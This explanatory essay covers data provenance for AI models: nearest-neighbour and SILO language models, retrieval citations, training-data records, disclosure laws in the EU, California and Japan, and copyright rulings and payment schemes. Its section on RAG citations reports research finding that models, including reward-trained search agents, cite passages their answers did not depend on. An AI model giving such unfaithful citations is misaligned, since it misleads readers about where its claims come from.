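The marks in an output reflect what the user asked for, because TokenTrace does not mark its training images. If someone asks for a harbour at dawn without naming a painter, the output won't carry the mark of a painter whose harbours influenced it, however strong that influence was. The marks could still be useful for paying artists when a prompt names them.

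### Looking up similar text for every token

A nearest-neighbour language model uses stored text directly in its predictions. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a trained network over a collection of text and saved an entry for every token. Each entry contains the token and the network's vector for the words before it. When the model writes, it computes the vector for the current text and finds the entries with the closest vectors, 1,024 of them in the main experiments. Closer entries get more weight, and the weights for each token add up to the store's probability for that token. The final prediction is

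p = λ × p(store) + (1 − λ) × p(network)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developers choose. In one test on Wikipedia text, 0.25 worked best.

Suppose the prompt is "Marie Curie was born in the city of", and the search finds three entries:

| Source of the entry | Next token | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Page about the Curie museum | Warsaw | 0.5 |
| Encyclopedia article on Marie Curie | Warsaw | 0.3 |
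| Biography of her daughter Irène | Paris | 0.2 |

The store gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.8. If the network gives it 0.4 and λ is 0.25, the final probability is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. The store supplies 0.2 of that, so 40% of the probability is traceable to stored entries. The museum page alone supplies 0.125, or 25%.

These shares differ from leave-one-out effects. If someone deletes the museum page, the other two entries take over its weight and the store's probability for "Warsaw" falls to 0.6. The final probability becomes 0.45, a drop of 0.05 rather than 0.125. But researchers can compute this effect almost instantly, without retraining. Steerling's search differs mainly in that deleting a stored passage would leave the answer the same.

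The calculation is complete only if the network never trained on the museum page. In Khandelwal and colleagues' first experiments, the store contained the network's own training text, so the network's 0.4 and the vectors that determine which entries are closest could also depend on the page.

A store made from the training text improved predictions considerably, lowering perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. In another test, a network trained on 100 million tokens and given a store of about 3 billion scored 13.73. The same kind of network trained on all 3 billion tokens scored 15.17, so looking the text up worked better than training on it.

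*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) points out that an ordinary language model also compares the vector for the current text with other vectors in its last step. But it has only one vector for each token in its vocabulary, and training mixes every occurrence of the token into that vector. The store keeps each occurrence separate, so its part of the prediction is traceable.

Better predictions of the next token don't always produce better answers. *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (2024) tested models that look up similar text in a store, using networks of 7 to 8 billion parameters and stores of up to 610 million tokens. Across 22 datasets, the models did better on some tasks that rely on memory but struggled with reasoning. Finding similar text helps a model recall a name, but there may be no passage to copy when the model has to work out something new.

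### Keeping restricted text out of the network

In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) avoid overlap between the network's training data and the store. They train the network only on text that is out of copyright or under a permissive licence, and put copyrighted or private text in the store. Any number of owners can then withdraw their text without retraining. They can withdraw a single document, whereas FlexOlmo's removable experts each hold a whole dataset.

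On eight kinds of text that were mostly unlike SILO's training data, such as news and emails, a SILO network of 1.3 billion parameters had an average perplexity of 19.0 without a store. Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on restricted text, had an average of 11.3. Giving SILO a store of similar material for each kind of text lowered its average to 12.0, which closes about 90% of the gap. This comparison favors SILO somewhat, because Pythia had no store and also improves when given one.

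Min and colleagues tested removal on the seven *Harry Potter* books. They measured how well the model predicted each book when the store contained the other six, and again when it contained none of them. Removing the other books raised the average perplexity from 12.9 to 16.5, close to the 17.4 of the network with no store. The entries also show where a prediction came from. When the model predicted the word "Azkaban" in the sixth book, the closest entry was a sentence in the fourth about a character being sent there.

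Deleting a book removes everything that its stored text contributed, but quotations from it may remain in other entries or in the network's training text. The store also slows the model considerably, and a larger store slows it more. Min and colleagues acknowledge that SILO can still copy restricted text while that text is in the store, and that developers may need permission to put it there.

More recent work stores facts instead of every token. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) extracts facts from the training text and puts them in a database. It also adds a lookup request and its result to the text alongside each fact. For example, a request for Curie's birthplace might return "Warsaw". The training loss excludes the returned value, so training teaches the model when to look up a fact but does little to make it memorize the answer.

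*Co-LMLM* (2026) develops the idea further and tests whether deleting database entries makes the model forget. On a standard test called TOFU, a statistical comparison could not distinguish the model after deletion from one that had never trained on the forgotten examples. Blocking all lookups substantially reduced the model's factual precision. Both results suggest that most of the facts are in the database, though the statistical comparison may have missed a difference. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) treats this as an open question and separately examines what such a model can still produce from its parameters and from its database after a deletion.

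### Retrieved pages and the citations that follow them

Chatbots that search the web use a simpler method, usually called retrieval-augmented generation. The software finds relevant pages, puts passages from them into the prompt, and instructs the model to answer with citations. The model is an ordinary network. Readers can open a cited page and check whether it supports the claim.

Citation quality depends heavily on the search. Huang and colleagues compared retrieved citations with ones their model recalled from training. The retrieved citations were better when the search was good and worse when it was poor. Combining the two methods generally worked best.

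Todd Carpenter complained about tools that add citations after generating a statement, a practice researchers call post-rationalization. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation faithful only if the answer causally depends on the cited document. A model that learned the capital of Germany during training can correctly cite a retrieved page even if its answer didn't depend on that page.

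Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a citation moves to the wrong passage. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a question and five passages, and required one citation per sentence. They then copied four consecutive words from a sentence in the answer to the end of a passage the sentence had not cited, and asked the question again. The originally cited passage stayed in the prompt.

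In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9–15% of citations moved to the altered passage, compared with 3% on a set based on web pages.

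Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from this model by rewarding correct answers. None moved its citations significantly less often than the original model, and one moved them about 3 percentage points more often on the web questions. This makes sense because an agent that cites the wrong page for a right answer still gets its full reward. However, the agents were given fixed passages, so the test doesn't measure how they cite pages they find themselves.

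Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one in seven citations on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, but their test supports only the weaker claim that copying words into another passage can move about that share of citations to it. Before the words were copied, the model cited the passage about Ledger and may well have used it. Afterwards, the cartoon summary contained part of the answer, so citing it could count as following the instructions, as Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge. A citation that doesn't move could also be unfaithful, if the model answered from its training rather than from the passage. The true share could therefore be higher or lower, and it may differ for the much larger models behind commercial assistants.

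A more direct test is to change the facts in the retrieved pages. If "Warsaw" were replaced with "Kraków" in every page about Curie and the model answered "Kraków", it must have relied on the pages. If it still answered "Warsaw", the answer came from its parameters. Changing only the cited page wouldn't be enough, because the model could get "Warsaw" from another page. Anyone who controls the prompt can run this test without retraining the model, which makes reliance on retrieved text far easier to measure than reliance on training data.

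Even when the model relies on a page, a citation doesn't cover the "glue" that Loukides and O'Reilly mentioned, such as the model's ability to connect two statements on the page, or its choice of that page over the others. These come from its training. The page may also have been in the training data, in which case removing it from the search results would not remove its influence on the network.

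## Training-data records and the proof that each use of provenance needs

Developers can keep a record of their training data outside the model, without changing the network or how it answers. Keeping this record adds almost nothing to the cost of training. Lawmakers have mostly asked for this kind of provenance.

### What a record holds

Apache Sourcelume is free software that gives developers a common format for data records. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes two types of record. A dataset record gives the dataset's origin, its licence and the chain of people or organisations that have handled it. A model record lists the datasets used in training, with the number of tokens from each and its share of the total. The developer also marks the list as complete, partial or undisclosed.

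Developers can sign these records cryptographically. As Goodyear explains in the Apache Software Foundation's *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects* (2026), anyone can then verify who made a statement and that it hasn't changed. But a signature doesn't guarantee that the statement is true, because a developer could sign a list it calls complete that leaves out a collection of pirated books.

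Sourcelume's records describe whole datasets, which is too coarse for a novelist who wants to know about one book. A record for each document would need to contain:

- the address it came from and the date of collection
- who collected it, passed it on or edited it
- its licence
- a fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the exact text or image
- how many times training used it, and at which stage

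The records would take little storage. At 200 bytes each, records for the 3.2 billion documents that OLMoTrace searches would take 640 gigabytes, a few percent of the space the text needs. Determining which licence applies is harder. Nierbeck and Goodyear cite a 2024 audit in which popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of datasets. Even a page with a clear licence may quote a poem that the licence doesn't cover.

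Changing one comma changes a text's fingerprint, so a developer would also need a searchable index of the text itself to find excerpts and altered copies.

### What current rules require

The rules in the EU, California and Japan all ask for much less than this:

| Rule | Smallest unit that developers name | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| EU training-content summary | A website, for the top 10% by amount of content collected | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
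| California's AB 2013 | The source or owner of a dataset | No mechanism in the law itself |
| Japan's code | A type of data, or a web address if someone asks | None |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out its form. The summary covers every stage of training, but not the pages a chatbot looks up while answering. Developers report the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. If they license data, they only have to disclose that they have licensing agreements and whether these cover text, images or other media.

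A photographer whose pictures are on a large photo-sharing site would probably find the site's name in the summary, but not her own. If her pictures are only on her own small website, the summary probably wouldn't list it. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they used an unlisted site. Its AI Office, which began enforcing the rules in August 2026, won't check whether a developer used a particular work. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

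California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" with twelve items (AGORA, *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*). These include whether the datasets contain any copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when the data was collected. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* that the law doesn't define "high-level". Almost any large collection of web pages contains some copyrighted text, so an author learns very little from a "yes" to the copyright question.

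Japan's code, adopted in August 2026, is voluntary but allows more specific questions. In *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, the Cabinet Office asks developers to follow three principles or explain why they don't. Under the first, developers publish an outline of their models, data and safeguards, including whether they keep training logs. Under the second, a rights holder preparing legal action can ask whether the training data includes a particular web address. Under the third, users can ask the same about a page that resembles something they generated, if they promise not to use the answer in litigation. Both questions are about the address, so the answer could be "no" even if the developer had collected the same work from a pirate site.

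Five companies filed statements on the first day, 26 October, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず*. SB Intuitions agreed to answer questions about addresses within reason. ABEJA declined because it doesn't have the addresses its training data came from. Google also declined, saying that its models don't store source addresses, that it has no system for reliably telling outsiders whether it used a particular address, and that disclosure could reveal trade secrets or security information.

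Google's first reason is irrelevant, because a developer can keep a list of addresses in an ordinary database. The second describes a system Google hasn't built, and the third is a real conflict of interests that no technical method will settle. ABEJA's answer shows why developers need to keep records from the start, since nobody can recover the addresses from the finished model.

### What the summaries leave out

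In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) criticises the EU and California rules for requiring companies to disclose what is in a dataset but not why. Companies don't explain how their crawlers choose pages, for example, and earlier research found that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. Documentation written afterwards also tends to make improvised decisions look orderly. OpenAI's disclosure under the California law mentions public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data, but rights holders can't learn from it whether their works are included.

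Orr concludes that more detail about the contents of training data might not make companies more accountable. This is convincing for someone studying bias, who needs to know which texts the developers rejected and why, but less so for the photographer, who could answer her yes-or-no question from a sufficiently detailed record.

Companies also have reasons to stay vague. Orr notes that copyright lawsuits encourage secrecy. *AI's Black Box Has Entered the Chain of Title* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that a detailed answer under Japan's code could give a rights holder grounds for a claim. xAI challenged California's law, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing.

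Even a perfect record of the training data is the same for every output, so it cannot show which documents influenced a particular one. It can rule out a document as a source, but only if the record is complete and the data contains no copies or paraphrases of that document.

### The proof that each use needs

Different uses of provenance can tolerate different errors, so the cheapest adequate method varies:

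| Use | Kind of provenance | Tolerable error | Cheapest method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging a model | Causal influence, usually of groups of examples | High, because engineers can test a suspect before acting | Search for suspicious text or group influence scores by topic, then retrain without it |
| Paying contributors | Data record | Moderate, if errors don't consistently favour the same people | A record of use and an agreed formula |
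| Proving copying | Data record and similarity | Low, because a mistake could decide a lawsuit | The record, plus a search for long or distinctive matches |
| Deleting personal data | Data record to find it, and removal of its causal influence | Very low, because one missed copy may be enough to reveal it | Delete it from a lookup store, or retrain the parts that saw it |
| Citing sources in research | Support | Low, but readers can check each citation | Retrieve documents and quote the relevant passage |

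A method can be wrong about single documents and still be useful for debugging. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026) found that influence scores for single documents in OLMo 3 7B's training data were too noisy to show where the model's abilities came from. The researchers combined the scores into 576 groups, one for each pairing of 24 topics with 24 formats, and found that social reasoning and scientific reasoning depended on different groups. When they made the model unlearn high-scoring topics, such as literature for social reasoning, its score on the matching test fell more than when it unlearned random text from within the topic. They describe this as partial confirmation, which may be enough for an engineer deciding where to look for bad data.

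For research citations, the Creative Commons essay *Attribution in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that retrieval makes it practical to credit sources, but it also reports that over 30% of responses from leading search-enabled models cited none.

A reader may also want to know which of the retrieved passages were enough to produce the answer. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) presents BLIP, a method that looks for a small part of the supplied text from which the model gives the same answer as from the whole. It works with any language model and costs about as much as the original question. It handles redundancy better than leave-one-out tests because it can return each of two biographies of Curie as sufficient by itself. The test does not help when the model can already answer from its training, because it might then answer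 "Warsaw" given any passage or none.

Deleting personal data is the most demanding use of provenance. A filter that stops a chatbot from printing someone's address is easy to add, but the address may remain in the model's parameters. To retrain the model without it, a developer must first find every copy in the training data, and can't tell from a list of URLs that a person's details appear on a page about someone else.

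### Attribution decay and copyright

Under US law, people who claim that a picture copies theirs usually have to show that its maker had access to their work and that the two are substantially similar. Producing the same picture independently isn't infringement. Dai and Gifford suggest that attribution decay affects the access requirement. When removing a picture from the training data leaves the output unchanged, they write, this "ostensibly provides a refutation of access".

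But access normally means an opportunity to see the work. If a record lists the picture among the training data, the model had that opportunity, regardless of how removing the picture affects the output. The experiment is closer to evidence of independent creation, since it suggests that the model would have made the same image without the picture. Even that evidence is weakened by the possibility that copies or imitations in the training data had the same effect as the picture.

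Gifford told MIT that the findings raise questions about fair use (the US rule that permits some copying without a licence), whether outputs can be copyrighted, and how authors get paid. He thinks companies that deny making derivatives of people's work should revise their models so that they can prove it. In practice, this would mean building ablatable models. Reliable attribution would let a court determine whether a resemblance came from copying or coincidence, but James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, says in the same article that he expects it to fail for the models that matter. Courts would then have to assess copying in other ways.

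Dai and Gifford themselves raise the objection that companies could then get around copyright protection by collecting enough data. Dai told Yavuz that if training counts as infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is". Yavuz replies that a company could still be liable for the training itself. This answers much of the objection, because the developer copies a work when it downloads it, regardless of what the model later outputs.

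### How courts have treated copying

Two US rulings from June 2025 illustrate the distinction. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, federal judges in California held that training language models on the plaintiffs' books was fair use. Neither judge had to trace an output to a source, because the files the companies had downloaded were the evidence of access. Similarity mattered little, because the plaintiffs in *Bartz* didn't claim that Claude had given users copies of their books, and in *Kadrey* Meta's model wouldn't reproduce more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book. The judge in *Bartz* considered the pirated copies Anthropic had kept in a permanent library separately, and didn't excuse them.

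Courts disagree about whether models contain copies of their training data. In November 2025, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the model doesn't store them. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics that they had memorized. The 2026 ruling against Suno, also from Munich, concerned memorized music.

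Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to take a practical approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases, though he and Cooper also call this outcome unsatisfying as policy. Under this standard, a model could contain a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* but not of most of the other books that Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract. Proof would require an extraction test on each work, but not influence functions or a new architecture.

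More than a hundred US lawsuits over generative AI are pending, so the law could change quickly. In autumn 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against a defunct legal research startup in a dispute over content from the Westlaw database. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested in such cases almost immediately. In the New York cases brought by authors and publishers against OpenAI, the parties were still arguing over summary judgment in late October.

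### Paying for use without tracing outputs

Paying artists according to leave-one-out effects would leave most of them with almost nothing because of attribution decay, and calculating exact Shapley values would take too much computation. Paying for use in training is simpler and requires only a record of that use and a price.

Anthropic's settlement of the *Bartz* case worked much like this. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million listed books, and nobody had to work out how much any book had influenced Claude. The payment was for past copying and did not license future training.

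Whether developers owe such payments is disputed. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in a brief supporting the plaintiffs in the OpenAI cases that robust markets for training licences already exist and that courts should recognise harm to them. Sag (2026) replies in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that licensing content at the scale of the internet is impossible, and that deals made to gain access or avoid lawsuits don't establish a wider market. Both could be right about different sources. A developer can negotiate with a news publisher, but not with the unknown owners of billions of web pages. Better attribution wouldn't solve that problem, because it would identify the pages but not their owners.

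The payment formula matters as much as the training-data record. Suppose a developer sets aside $10 million for a training set of a trillion tokens and pays authors in proportion to the length of their work. A novelist with ten books of 150,000 tokens each would receive $15. At the flat rate per book from the *Bartz* settlement, the same ten books would earn $30,000. Payment by length also rewards people who publish large amounts of worthless text.

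Developers can also pay for some uses after training. If a user's prompt names a painter, or a chatbot puts a newspaper article into its prompt, an ordinary log can record the use and trigger a fee. A painter who is never named in a prompt could still receive the payment for training.
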